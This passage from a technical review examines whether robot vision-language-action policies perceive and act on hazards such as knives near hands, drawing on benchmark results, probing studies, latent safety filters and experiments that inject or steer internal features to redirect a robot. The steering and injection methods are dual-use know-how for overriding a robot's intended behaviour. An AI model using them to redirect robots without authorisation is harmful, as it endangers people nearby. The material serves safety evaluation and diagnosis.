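No model scored higher than InternVL3.5-8B's 22 per cent. The high figures in the first column are weak evidence of recognition, because every clip contains a hazard and a model that always warned would score 100 per cent. In one clip, InternVL3.5-8B warned 1.6 seconds before the arm began lowering frozen food into hot oil, when the robot might still have been doing something harmless. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025 and their makers have since released much stronger models, so the table doesn't show what the best current models can do.

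Speed is also a problem. Pu and colleagues built their own monitor, in which a small model watches continuously and passes doubtful cases to a larger one. It took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, but they note that hazards in moving scenes typically develop within one second. A monitor this slow might respond in time to the container in the microwave, but not to a knife that is 0.4 seconds from reaching a hand.

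Other tests include scenes without a hazard. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) has 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint and labelled every half second. Some show routine activity that only looks alarming. Vision-language models missed certain hazards and could be misled by visual cues. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a model explores a simulated home and reports what is dangerous. The best model scored about 35 per cent on a measure that combines the share of hazards found with the share of reports that are correct. A human inspector scored 98 per cent on part of the test.

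These benchmarks all score a model's answers, so they can't separate a perceptual failure from a cognitive one. Pu and colleagues tried to separate the two by checking whether a model's explanation mentioned the objects involved. But a model can fail to mention an object that a probe could read from its features.

### RoboShackles and the limits of generated video

Most robot policies have no output that flags hazards, so *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu et al., 2026) examined the movements that policies predict. The researchers took the first frames of real robot-arm videos and added a hazard with an image editor. In some scenes, a knife replaced the object the robot was about to pick up, and a human hand replaced the place it was heading for. In others, they added a gas stove with a pot of oil on it, filled almost to the brim. A video generator then produced a clip of the accident.

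The test set has 1,200 clips, 200 in each of six categories: a hand, a whole person, fire, electricity, water and falling objects. Each policy received only a clip's edited first frame and an instruction. In the hand and person categories, the instruction told the robot to hurt someone. In the other four, the instruction sounded harmless, so a safe response required anticipating the accident. A response counted as safe only if the numbers describing the arm's movement stayed below 0.01 at every predicted step.

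Ten of the thirteen policies, including π0.5, failed on every clip, and the other three failed on 96 to 99.9 per cent. The policies therefore don't freeze when shown a hazard. But the failure rates are poor evidence about what the policies represent, because pulling the knife away from the hand counts as unsafe, just as stabbing does. The policies also express movement in different formats, so a movement of 0.01 probably isn't the same distance for each.

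Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned one policy, World Guidance, on 6,000 ordinary demonstrations and 6,000 hazardous examples for which the right response was to stay still. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 98.9 to 9.7 per cent. The rate after fine-tuning was lowest for knives near hands (0.5 per cent) and highest for falling objects (18 per cent). The policy still completed ordinary simulated tasks, so it had not simply learned to stop moving, but it completed them less often. On one set of tasks, its success rate fell from 73.7 to 64.1 per cent.

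The vision encoder was frozen, so its features may already have distinguished hazardous scenes from safe ones, but this result has two other possible explanations. All the hazardous images had been edited, while the safe ones were original recordings, so the policy could have learned to detect traces of editing. In the hand and person categories, it could also have learned to refuse violent instructions without using the image. Testing the policy on edited images of harmless scenes, with ordinary instructions, would help rule these out.

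Researchers use generated video because filming real injuries would be unethical, but generated video has its own faults. Yin and colleagues describe clips in which objects float, pass through one another or appear from nowhere, and robots' arms change shape. Reviewers discarded clips with severe faults, but minor faults may remain, and any sudden glitch can change an encoder's features. Developers can avoid some of these faults by filming dummies, although a dummy hand doesn't bleed or pull away.

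### What changes inside a policy when harm appears

Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, used both test sets to study the internal features of three VLAs: VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA. They tested two fine-tuned versions of each, six models in total. They ran each model on the 1,200 RoboShackles clips and 306 generated clips from HomeSafe-Bench, sampling frames about a tenth of a second apart. They paired every frame with the same instruction, "complete the household task". The models processed each frame without memory of earlier ones.

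The researchers distinguished a hazard, such as a mug near the edge of a table, from its harmful consequence, such as the mug smashing. They wanted to know whether a model's features changed in an unusual way as the consequence approached and appeared. Let *H* be the features at one layer for the current frame, *H′* the features for the frame before it, and *Δt* the time between them. The rate of change is

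*δ = (H − H′)/Δt*

Vo and Phung measured this rate in calm frames, taken from before any harm was visible, and calculated the mean *μⱼ* and standard deviation *σⱼ* for each feature *j*. They then scored each frame by how far its change departed from the calm ones:

*Q = √[ Σⱼ (δⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ² ]*

They called *Q* "transition surprise". They added a small constant to each variance so that features that barely change couldn't dominate the score. The calm baseline for each clip came from other clips. They calculated *Q* at the end of the vision encoder, in the language model and in the part that generates actions.

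In all six models and on both test sets, *Q* in the vision encoder and language model rose relative to all calm frames as the harm approached, and peaked when the harm appeared. The parts that generate actions responded less.

That comparison is hard to interpret, because calm frames come from early in a clip and generated videos drift away from their starting image. Vo and Phung therefore compared each frame only with calm frames from the same second of a clip. On HomeSafe-Bench, the rise before impact disappeared and only the peak at impact remained. On RoboShackles, the earlier rise persisted, but its timing is uncertain because a vision-language model labelled the start of the harm in most of these clips. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, its labels were typically 0.4 seconds late, so some of the frames counted as "before" may already have shown the harm.

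Movement is another possible explanation. A falling mug changes the picture quickly whether it lands on a foot or a cushion. When the researchers compared frames with similar amounts of motion and change in appearance, the difference in *Q* near the harm fell to about a third of its original size, so much of the response was to motion and visual change. GR00T N1.7 was a partial exception, because its language model's features stayed unusual after the harm appeared, even compared with frames matched for time, visual change and type of danger.

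Vo and Phung say that unusual features don't establish that a model recognises danger. Their score, *Q*, measures how far features depart from normal but not in which direction, so a light going out could produce the same *Q* as a stabbing. To show that a model represents harm, a tester would need to find a pattern in the features that appears across many kinds of harm but not in harmless surprises. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) labelled danger and oddness separately and found a related weakness in vision-language models that answer questions, which often judged scenes dangerous because they were odd.

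### First movements towards the danger

Vo and Phung also examined which way each policy would move when harm was visible. They tested one version of each model on two frames from each clip, the one in which the harm first appeared and the last one. The videos contain no 3D measurements, so the researchers estimated the positions of the gripper and the danger, then placed a simulated arm and a marker at the same distance and angle. They called this simplified scene a "digital cousin".

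For GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA, they ran the first predicted command for 0.4 seconds. X-VLA predicts a target position, which they used directly. They then calculated

*R = (distance to danger before − distance after) / distance moved*

If a gripper starts 30 centimetres from a hand, moves 4 centimetres and ends 27 centimetres away, *R* = 3/4. Values above 0.5 count as moving straight at the danger, and values below −0.5 as moving away.

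On RoboShackles, all three policies mostly moved towards the danger. On HomeSafe-Bench, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA did too, but X-VLA moved towards it, away from it and sideways about equally often. These results cover only scenes that the researchers could reconstruct without guessing where the gripper was or adjusting its position. That left 815 of 2,157 RoboShackles frames and 166 of 399 HomeSafe-Bench frames, and removed most RoboShackles scenes showing a whole person.

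The researchers acknowledge that, because they did not run the same test on calm frames, the results can't show that danger changed the policies' behaviour. In many of these scenes, the accident happens to the object the robot is handling, so an arm that reaches towards a spilling pot may be doing what it would have done before the spill. The policies also received no wrist-camera view and no instruction that named an object, so their movements may differ from those in normal use. The experiment does show that visible harm was usually not enough to make these policies move away. Better-controlled evidence comes from driving. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) compared matched scenes with and without an obstacle and found that a VLA's features revealed the obstacle while its planned path still ran into it.

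### Opening or closing?

A half-open drawer looks the same whether someone is opening or closing it. An encoder that receives one image at a time can't distinguish the two, except by clues such as the position of a hand. Likewise, a robot arm halfway between a bench and a person could be moving toward either.

Bagad and Zisserman (2025) tested this in *Chirality in Action*. They drew 110 groups of opposite actions, such as opening and closing a door or folding and unfolding a cloth, from three collections of everyday videos, and trained a linear probe for each group. With DINOv2 features on one collection, Something-Something, a single frame from the start or end of a clip gave fair results, since it often shows the door already open or shut. Adding frames improved the results, up to about 16 frames.

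Averaging the features from those frames did noticeably worse than joining them end to end, because an average loses the order of the frames, just as averaging patches can lose the difference between left and right.

When Bagad and Zisserman kept the frames in order, features from the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 generally matched or beat those of much larger video models. An image encoder can therefore supply enough information to tell opening from closing if the next part of the system receives several frames in order. Bagad and Zisserman also trained a small network to compress DINOv2's features for 16 frames into two vectors, one for what stays constant in the clip and one for what changes. This network outperformed video models ten times its size on these pairs.

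Video encoders take in many frames at once. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced V-JEPA, compared it with image encoders including DINOv2. V-JEPA was more than 21 percentage points more accurate at recognising actions in Something-Something, a dataset where the answer depends on how things move. Image encoders did well on Kinetics-400, another dataset of human actions, where backgrounds such as a swimming pool are strong clues to the action. A robot developer who is told that an encoder "recognises actions" should therefore ask which test was used.

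The V-JEPA comparison used attentive probes, small networks that learn which patches and moments to weigh most heavily. These probes can extract more information than a linear probe, so their scores don't show that the information is linearly readable. Bagad and Zisserman used different probes and an easier two-way choice, so we can't tell from the two studies how much training on video adds.

The later *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports 77.3 per cent accuracy on Something-Something. It also tests whether the encoder's features help predict what a person in a kitchen will do next. The right action was among the probe's top five predictions about 40 per cent of the time, averaged over types of action. That was a strong result for research on anticipation, but it is too unreliable for a robot that needs to know when someone is about to reach across its path.

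### Task progress and past frames

Researchers have also looked for information about time inside VLAs. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Their best-known result is an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

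This score partly reflects a shortcut. When the researchers changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple, but kept the same images of a robot moving the pear, the probe's estimate hardly changed. It tracked how far the visible movement had advanced, regardless of the instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this weak decodability. Strong decodability, in their terms, requires a probe to stay correct when the facts that determine the answer change. A new probe trained with swapped instructions did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. The researchers labelled the swapped examples as showing no progress, which was only an approximation.

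The original probe can still be useful as an alarm. Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds. If the probe estimates after 10 seconds that 80 per cent of the task remains, rather than the expected 50 per cent, the robot may be stuck. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the difference between estimated and expected progress to detect when distorted camera images had pushed π0.5 outside familiar conditions. This method performed about as well as detectors trained on labelled failures. But it can miss hazards that don't delay the task, such as a robot slicing steadily towards someone's finger.

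To detect an approaching hand, a policy also needs some record of where the hand was a moment ago. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether three small VLAs that receive past frames retain such a record. They first tried to decode the previous frame from the features each model computes for its history. For Octo-Small (27 million parameters), the R² was 0.39, which seems to suggest a modest memory.

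However, two consecutive frames are nearly identical, so most of the previous one can be inferred from the current one. Liao and Cao subtracted everything a linear probe could predict from the current frame and tried to read what was left:

*unique past = previous frame − prediction from current frame*

Across 81 versions of the probe, the highest R² for this remainder was 0.019. The larger Octo-Base scored 0.015, and CronusVLA, which has a different design, scored −0.011. The remainder is the important part for safety because it includes any movement that the current frame doesn't reveal.

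Liao and Cao note that their result covers only information that is linearly related to the previous frame. A policy might store something more abstract, such as its progress through the task. The models are also small, with at most about half a billion parameters. A developer who relies on a policy to notice movement should repeat the test on that policy, since feeding it several frames doesn't guarantee that its features retain the differences between them.

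### Predicting the result of an action

Whether a scene is dangerous also depends on what the robot does next, so even perfect knowledge of the present and past is not enough to tell. A knife ten centimetres from a hand is safe if the robot is about to put it down and dangerous if the robot is about to swing it sideways. To choose between these movements, the robot needs to predict what each would do.

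Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, extend the linear probe to cover this. Let *x* be the physical state of the scene, *u* a sequence of actions, and *F_u(x)* the state after the robot has carried out those actions. Let *ψ* be a quantity that matters, such as the distance between a blade and a hand, and *z(x)* the model's features. The quantity allows action-conditioned linear probing if there is a rule that turns each action sequence into a list of weights *w(u)* such that

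*ψ(F_u(x)) = w(u) · z(x)*

for every state and every action sequence. An ordinary probe uses the same weights whatever the robot does next. Here the features stay the same and the weights change with the action, so one set of features could give a distance of 12 centimetres after "put the knife down" and 0 after "swing it left".

Jeong and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smoothly moving systems, a long enough list of features can have this property to any desired accuracy. They don't prove that a trained VLA has such features, and their result may not apply at the moment of impact, when forces change abruptly.

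The test on a real model used OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, on a simulated task with two mugs and two plates. At 404 points during the task, the simulated robot tried 32 different sequences of eight actions, and the mugs' final positions were recorded. Each sequence was summarised by the total of each command and by terms that depend on the order of the commands, since moving down and then closing the gripper has a different result from closing it first. The table gives R² on attempts the probes had not been trained on.

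| Quantity | Current value, ordinary probe | Value after the actions, ordinary probe | Value after the actions, action-conditioned probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, height | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| White mug, one horizontal direction | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, same direction | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

An ordinary probe could read a mug's present height almost perfectly but did much worse at predicting its height less than half a second later. Most of that drop in accuracy disappeared once the probe took the actions into account. A simpler probe, which assumed that an action has the same effect in every state, was less accurate at predicting how far the mugs would move, as one would expect, because raising the gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it. Knowing the action can't make up for features that give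 a poor reading of the present, as the results for horizontal position show.

The experiment is a proof of concept with one model and one simulated task, which included nothing the robot could hurt. A similar test for safety would measure the smallest distance between the gripper and a dummy hand during each sequence of actions. The hand should also move in some trials, because a real hand's future position doesn't depend only on the robot.

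Some systems make such predictions explicitly. V-JEPA 2-AC adds a predictor with about 300 million parameters to the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the next frame's features from the current features, the arm's position and a proposed action. The robot runs many possible actions through the predictor and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the features of a goal image. In reaching tests, this brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target. But a plan's score depends only on how close the final prediction is to the goal, with no penalty for hitting a person's hand on the way.

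A latent safety filter checks whether a robot's action would lead to a failure, such as a spill. The version in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) predicts the features that would follow from the action and uses a classifier to check them for failure. If the classifier finds one, the filter can replace the action with a safer one.

Such a filter depends on both the predictor and the encoder. In unfamiliar situations, the predictor can forecast a safe outcome when the real one would be a failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the predicted robot entered a failure region and then jumped to a safe position, which no real robot could do. If the encoder's features lack the information needed to recognise a hazard, better prediction won't help. *How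 Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows experimentally that the robot's behaviour can then become unsafe.

An encoder that loses a safety-relevant fact can also make a robot too cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same features, a safety filter must either allow the action in both or refuse it in both. For example, a robot whose encoder gives the same features for a hand and an empty rubber glove would have to stop for every glove or risk closing its gripper on someone's fingers.

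## Does the robot act on what its encoder represents?

A probe can't show whether a policy uses the information in its features, so researchers alter the features or the scene and watch what the robot does. Their experiments show that many policies respond mainly to a familiar scene, even when their features contain an instruction to do something else.

### How a readable fact goes unused

Suppose that a hand beside the gripper adds a pattern *v* to the features *z*, and that the only part of the policy receiving those features multiplies them by a table of weights *M*. If *Mv* = 0, then

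*M(z + v) = Mz*

and everything the policy computes afterwards is the same with or without the hand. A probe trained on *z* would still detect it.

Trained weights rarely cancel a pattern exactly, but they may give it very little influence on the robot's actions. This often happens to instructions. If every demonstration at one table setting shows the soup going into the basket, the policy can predict the movements from the picture without using the instruction.

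*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that linear probes on the late layers of five VLAs identified the kind of instruction the model had received more than 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Changing features during a rollout

In steering, a researcher strengthens, weakens or adds a pattern in the model's internal features while the robot works. In activation injection, the researcher records the features at some layer during task A, then writes them over the features at the same layer while the robot attempts task B. At each time step *t*,

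*features of B at t ← features of A at t*

and the rest of the model runs as usual.

The test should measure the whole rollout, because each movement changes the next camera image. The policy may correct a small change in one command, or the change may grow until the gripper misses the cup. Comparing single predicted commands doesn't show which will happen.

The most basic version of this test needs no access to the network's internals. A developer can swap a picture that shows a hand for a matching one that doesn't, while keeping the instruction and joint positions the same. This has the same effect on the policy as replacing the encoder's entire output for the first picture with its output for the second. Editing features becomes useful for finding out which layer, patch or pattern causes any change in the robot's actions.

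### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues used activation injection to test whether a policy's features represent a goal, such as "pick up the cup", or a path to a fixed place. They studied five VLAs of 450 million to 7 billion parameters, and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. They ran more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation.

In the main experiment on π0.5, researchers recorded features from the last two of the action expert's 18 layers during one task and injected them during another, while the policy received the second task's images and instruction. If the injected features represented a goal, the rest of the model might adapt that goal to the new scene, but if they represented a path, the arm would move as it had in the first task.

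To classify the result, the researchers compared the direction of the injected policy's commands with those from each task:

*D = similarity to the injected task − similarity to the current task*

A positive *D* counts as an override. The researchers left out near-ties, where *D* was between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Model | Number of trials | Overridden by the injected task | Completed the current task |
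|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The override rates are not directly comparable. A policy whose commands resembled neither task would still score about 50 per cent, since *D* would be positive half the time. Including near-ties, which were common in some models, left the rate for π0.5 at 99.6 per cent but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's to 77.9 per cent and X-VLA's to 39.5 per cent. GR00T's rate was only 6.7 per cent on another measure, based on gripper velocity. The evidence is therefore strong for π0.5, fairly strong for OpenVLA-OFT and uncertain for the others.

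SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent is an average of the results for its two parts. Injection into its action expert produced an override 78.6 per cent of the time, and the arm tended to reach for the wrong place. Injection into its vision-language part did so 25.6 per cent of the time, and the arm tended to stall. Grant and colleagues conclude that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert produces the path.

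Another experiment supports the first half of that conclusion. The researchers replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler, then added a single pattern to an early layer of the vision-language part. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 when they added a random pattern of the same size. Similar edits worked in three other models but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

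### The arm that returned to the old position

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a UR10e, an industrial arm, running a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. When the instruction named the toy and the injected features came from the stacking task, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. When the instruction was to stack the blocks and the features came from the toy task, the arm reached for the toy in all 26 trials and completed the toy task in 18, sometimes failing to grasp the toy. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

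The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position. It closed on nothing or, if another block was there, picked up that one. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

π0.5 starts each prediction from random numbers, and in the physical trials the researchers reused the random numbers from the recording. They had found in simulation that injection with the same random numbers reproduces the recorded commands exactly. An arm that repeats its old commands will return to the old position whatever its cameras show, so this result does not prove that the policy ignores where things are. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

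The experiment does show that the last layers of π0.5's action expert contain a particular path rather than a goal the model can still adapt. But only tests on ordinary inputs can show that ordinary policies depend too much on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a version of the simulated household benchmark LIBERO with the objects moved, on which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. They also found that changing the object's name in the instruction, with the scene unchanged, did not significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up.

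They interpret their 99 per cent probe accuracy as evidence that the fault lies in the action part of the model. Huang and colleagues had seen a fine-tuned π0.5 fail on a real robot when objects moved, and blamed changes in the vision encoder. The probe result can't settle this, because the probes decoded the instruction, not the object's position. A probe for position, trained on the encoder's output, would test this directly.

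### When the familiar scene wins

Changing the instruction also tests what a policy uses, without altering the features. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO's layouts but asked the robot to do a different, feasible task in each, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background in training. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the requested task, and whether it did the original training task instead.

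| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Did the training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |

To check whether the models had failed because they didn't recognise the requested objects, Fang and colleagues repeated one set of instructions with the training task's object removed. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The instructions and requested objects hadn't changed, so in many of the earlier failures the model could probably find the requested object but chose the familiar one.

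Removing the instruction altogether gave similar evidence. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1 per cent of LIBERO's ordinary tasks, and π0.5 completed 51.7 per cent. Both completed only about 10 per cent of the one set of tasks in which the scene stays fixed and only the instruction distinguishes the goals. Grant and colleagues found the same pattern, but with large differences between models. On tasks with a different object in each scene, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96 per cent of the time with an empty instruction, while SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts.

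The problem also occurs on physical robots. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a Franka arm on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups and one each of picking up the left and right cups. When they asked for the left or right cup, the gripper touched the requested cup in only 20 to 30 per cent of trials. A household robot with this fault might pass a test on its usual task and then fail to obey "leave the knife where it is".

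These tests are about instructions, but a policy could ignore a person's hand in a familiar scene for the same reason. This is consistent with Vo and Phung's finding that visible harm rarely made policies move away.

### How much can steering change?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons whose contribution to a model's output resembled words such as "fast", "slow" or "up". They then held groups of these neurons at a fixed strength. In simulation, OpenVLA moved its gripper 28 per cent further per step on average when they held the "fast" neurons than when they held the "slow" ones.

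On a real UR5 arm running a variant of π0, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest predicted movements. Steering the "high" and "fast" neurons had almost no effect. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, so the speed result describes the model's predictions, not a complete steered rollout.

The method in Buurmeijer and colleagues' *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a linear probe to steer as well as to read. If the probe's reading is *f = w·z + b* and the desired value is *f\**, the smallest change that produces it is

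*z′ = z + (f\* − f) w / ‖w‖²*

This takes little enough computation to apply while the robot is moving. Grant and colleagues report that it changed both how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose on a real arm. Swann and colleagues also changed π0.5's choice of object on a real arm, by adjusting components of a sparse autoencoder while the instruction was empty. With no instruction, the edit only had to supply a missing goal, and it may not be strong enough to override a competing one.

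Swann and colleagues also sorted components into general and memorised ones. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a similar division, based on how many rollouts a component appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly. A memorised component responds to a particular episode, object or fragment of movement. A developer who finds a "hand" component should check which kind it is, because one that is active in only one demonstration is unlikely to help with a new person's hand.

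The size of the effect depends heavily on which part of the model researchers edit. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) switched off one component at a time. They chose components whose activity changed at key moments in the movement, such as a grasp or release.

| Part of the model | Success rate before | Chosen component off | Random component off |
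|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

One fact may be split among several components, so the small effect in π0.5's vision-language part doesn't mean that the robot could do without it. In Grant and colleagues' tests, switching off a single component had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

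Some edits changed how the robot did a task without making it fail. When Jin and colleagues amplified a randomly chosen component of π0.5's action expert by 50%, the arm lifted a bowl 6 centimetres higher on average and succeeded in all 30 trials. In other cases, the success rate jumped between normal and almost zero over a narrow range of strengths. On their real arm, they limited the edits because a badly chosen strength could cause large movements and endanger people nearby. Steering is therefore useful for diagnosis, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to keep a robot away from someone.

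The most precise redirection comes from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), whose method groups related components into blocks of three. The researchers told a robot running the VLA MolmoAct2 to put one object, such as an apple, in a basket, and edited the features of the object's name to redirect the robot to another, such as a banana. With two or three blocks edited, the robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and finished the task in 93 per cent of them. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the figures were 88 and 75 per cent.

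The objects and basket were in new random positions in every trial, so the robot had to find the banana with its cameras. The UR10e, by contrast, returned to an old position. The robot could still use its camera images after an edit to the goal early in the model, whereas an injection into the last layers replaced what the model had computed from those images.

### When a good reconstruction breaks the robot

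A sparse autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and still make a policy fail when its reconstructions replace the original activations. Grant and colleagues tested this by training sparse autoencoders on π0.5's action expert and running the policy on the reconstructions. One autoencoder reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variance, but using it cut the average success rate on LIBERO from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

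That version averaged the features over the 50 future steps that π0.5 predicts at once. If most of the variance is common to all 50 steps, averaging can preserve it while erasing the differences between reaching, gripping and letting go. A second version handled each step separately and kept the success rate at 81.3 per cent.

Whether averaging helped depended on the model. X-VLA did better with averaging (80 per cent) than without it (51 per cent), while SmolVLA did equally well either way. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher puts the reconstruction back. When Grant and colleagues kept the original features and added only the autoencoder's edit, most of the damage from averaging disappeared in the three models they tested, which did not include π0.5.

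The robot can also fail when positions are not averaged. Jin and colleagues kept every position separate, and their reconstructions of OpenVLA's features captured between 91 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. The robot still failed almost every task when they inserted the reconstructions at any of three earlier layers. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can switch it to a different value, and the errors build up. π0.5, whose outputs are continuous, kept a success rate of at least 95 per cent in the same test. Before drawing conclusions from an autoencoder's components, a developer should run the robot on its reconstructions to check that it still works.

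### Are injected features too unnatural?

Injection gives a network combinations of features that it would never compute itself, so the resulting behaviour may be poor evidence of how the robot normally works. Grant and colleagues found that, at one of the two layers, their injected features were on average 2.6 times as far from the centre of the normal range as ordinary features. Only 0.4 per cent of the injected features fell within the range that covers 95 per cent of ordinary ones.

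Their best reply is a control in which they injected random patterns of the same size, which were at least as unnatural. The arm's commands then resembled the recorded task only 45.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so strange input alone doesn't make π0.5 replay a particular task. They also mixed recorded features with live ones. The robot followed the recorded task in 4 of 35 rollouts when a quarter of the mix was recorded, and in 34 when half was. A partial change was therefore enough to redirect the robot, but even the quarter mix disrupted it, and it completed its own task in only 19 of 35 rollouts.

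These controls show that the content of the injected features matters, but not that the same features control the robot in normal use. Other checks by Grant and colleagues suggest that the replay is less exact than "99.6 per cent" implies. In one test, shuffling the recorded time steps lowered the override rate only from 100 to 87 per cent, so the measure seems to capture the general direction of movement more than the exact path.

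Developers can reduce the problem by swapping features between matched frames, because both sets then come from nearly the same situation. They should also confirm any finding by making an ordinary change to the scene. Fang and colleagues set a good example by removing the familiar object, since the policy then received only images it could encounter in normal use.

### From diagnosis to repair

A developer needs a behavioural test and a probe on the same images to tell whether the encoder doesn't represent a hand or the policy doesn't use that representation. The developer runs the policy on matched scenes with and without a dummy hand beside the gripper. If the arm moves the same way in both, the developer trains probes to detect the hand from the encoder's output and from later stages. If the arm stops for the hand, swapping the features of a few image patches at a time can help show whether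 it is responding to the hand or to something else, such as a sleeve.

| Finding | Likely fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| A person can't find the hand in the resized image | Camera or resolution | Move the camera closer or keep more pixels |
| A person can see the hand, but no probe can detect it in the encoder's output | Encoder | Change the encoder or fine-tune it |
| Probes detect the hand in the encoder's output but not after the projector | Projector | Keep more patches or retrain the projector |
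| Probes detect the hand at every stage, but the arm moves as if it weren't there | Policy | Add demonstrations in which the hand is the only reason to stop |
| The robot finds the requested object only when the familiar one is gone | Familiar scene outweighs the instruction | Demonstrate several tasks in each scene |
| The robot fails in one layout but succeeds in similar ones | Dependence on trained positions | Demonstrate the task with objects in more places |

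Grant and colleagues add two rules for models with a separate action expert. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action expert, and if it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the vision-language part. The rules come from faults the researchers injected, so developers should use them as a guide to where to look first. For example, if the encoder misrepresented a cup's position, the arm could also move confidently to the wrong place.

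A few well-chosen demonstrations can sometimes change what a policy responds to. In Fang and colleagues' tests on the Franka arm, π0.5 never put a cup in the basket when its training included no demonstrations of that task in that scene. With two demonstrations, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials.

They also tried a repair that leaves the original model unchanged. It compares the movement the policy predicts with the instruction to the movement predicted from vision alone, and exaggerates the difference:

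*final movement = vision-only movement + 1.5 × (movement with instruction − vision-only movement)*

If the prediction from vision alone is to move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left and the instruction reduces that to 6, multiplying the instruction's effect by 1.5 gives a final movement of 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 10) = 4 centimetres. With a separately trained vision-only model, this method raised π0.5's success rate on the unfamiliar instructions from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent. It can't help if the instruction makes no difference to the predicted movement. It also increased the computing time for each prediction from 80 to about 133 milliseconds, a delay that matters if a hand is approaching.

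Leaving out a small amount of training data can also remove a useful behaviour. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* identified the movements in π0.5's fine-tuning data that showed robots recovering from a missed grasp, 1.4 per cent of the total, and excluded them from training. The retrained robot took at least four times as long to reopen its gripper after closing it too early, yet it succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials. A developer who cleans a dataset by deleting clumsy or interrupted demonstrations could remove the only examples of a robot stopping for a person, and the usual success rate might not reveal the loss.

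## Do good encoder test scores predict a robot that works?

Training and testing a policy on every candidate encoder can take days, so developers would like to choose an encoder using a probe that takes minutes. Several research teams have compared encoders' probe scores with the success rates of policies trained on them. In some simulators the two correlate fairly closely, but in others the encoder with the better score can produce the less successful policy. None of the comparisons measured how a robot behaves near people.

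### The simulator as answer key

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, tested nine encoders. Two were trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet. The others were CLIP, R3M, two generations of DINO, a masked autoencoder (MAE), the image generator Stable Diffusion, and MoCo v3, which is trained on images without captions.

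A simulator already stores each object's position, which someone would have to measure before probing for it in a real photograph. The researchers took each object's true position, orientation, size and material from the simulator, along with the scene's type of lighting, the robot's joint angles and the pose of its gripper.

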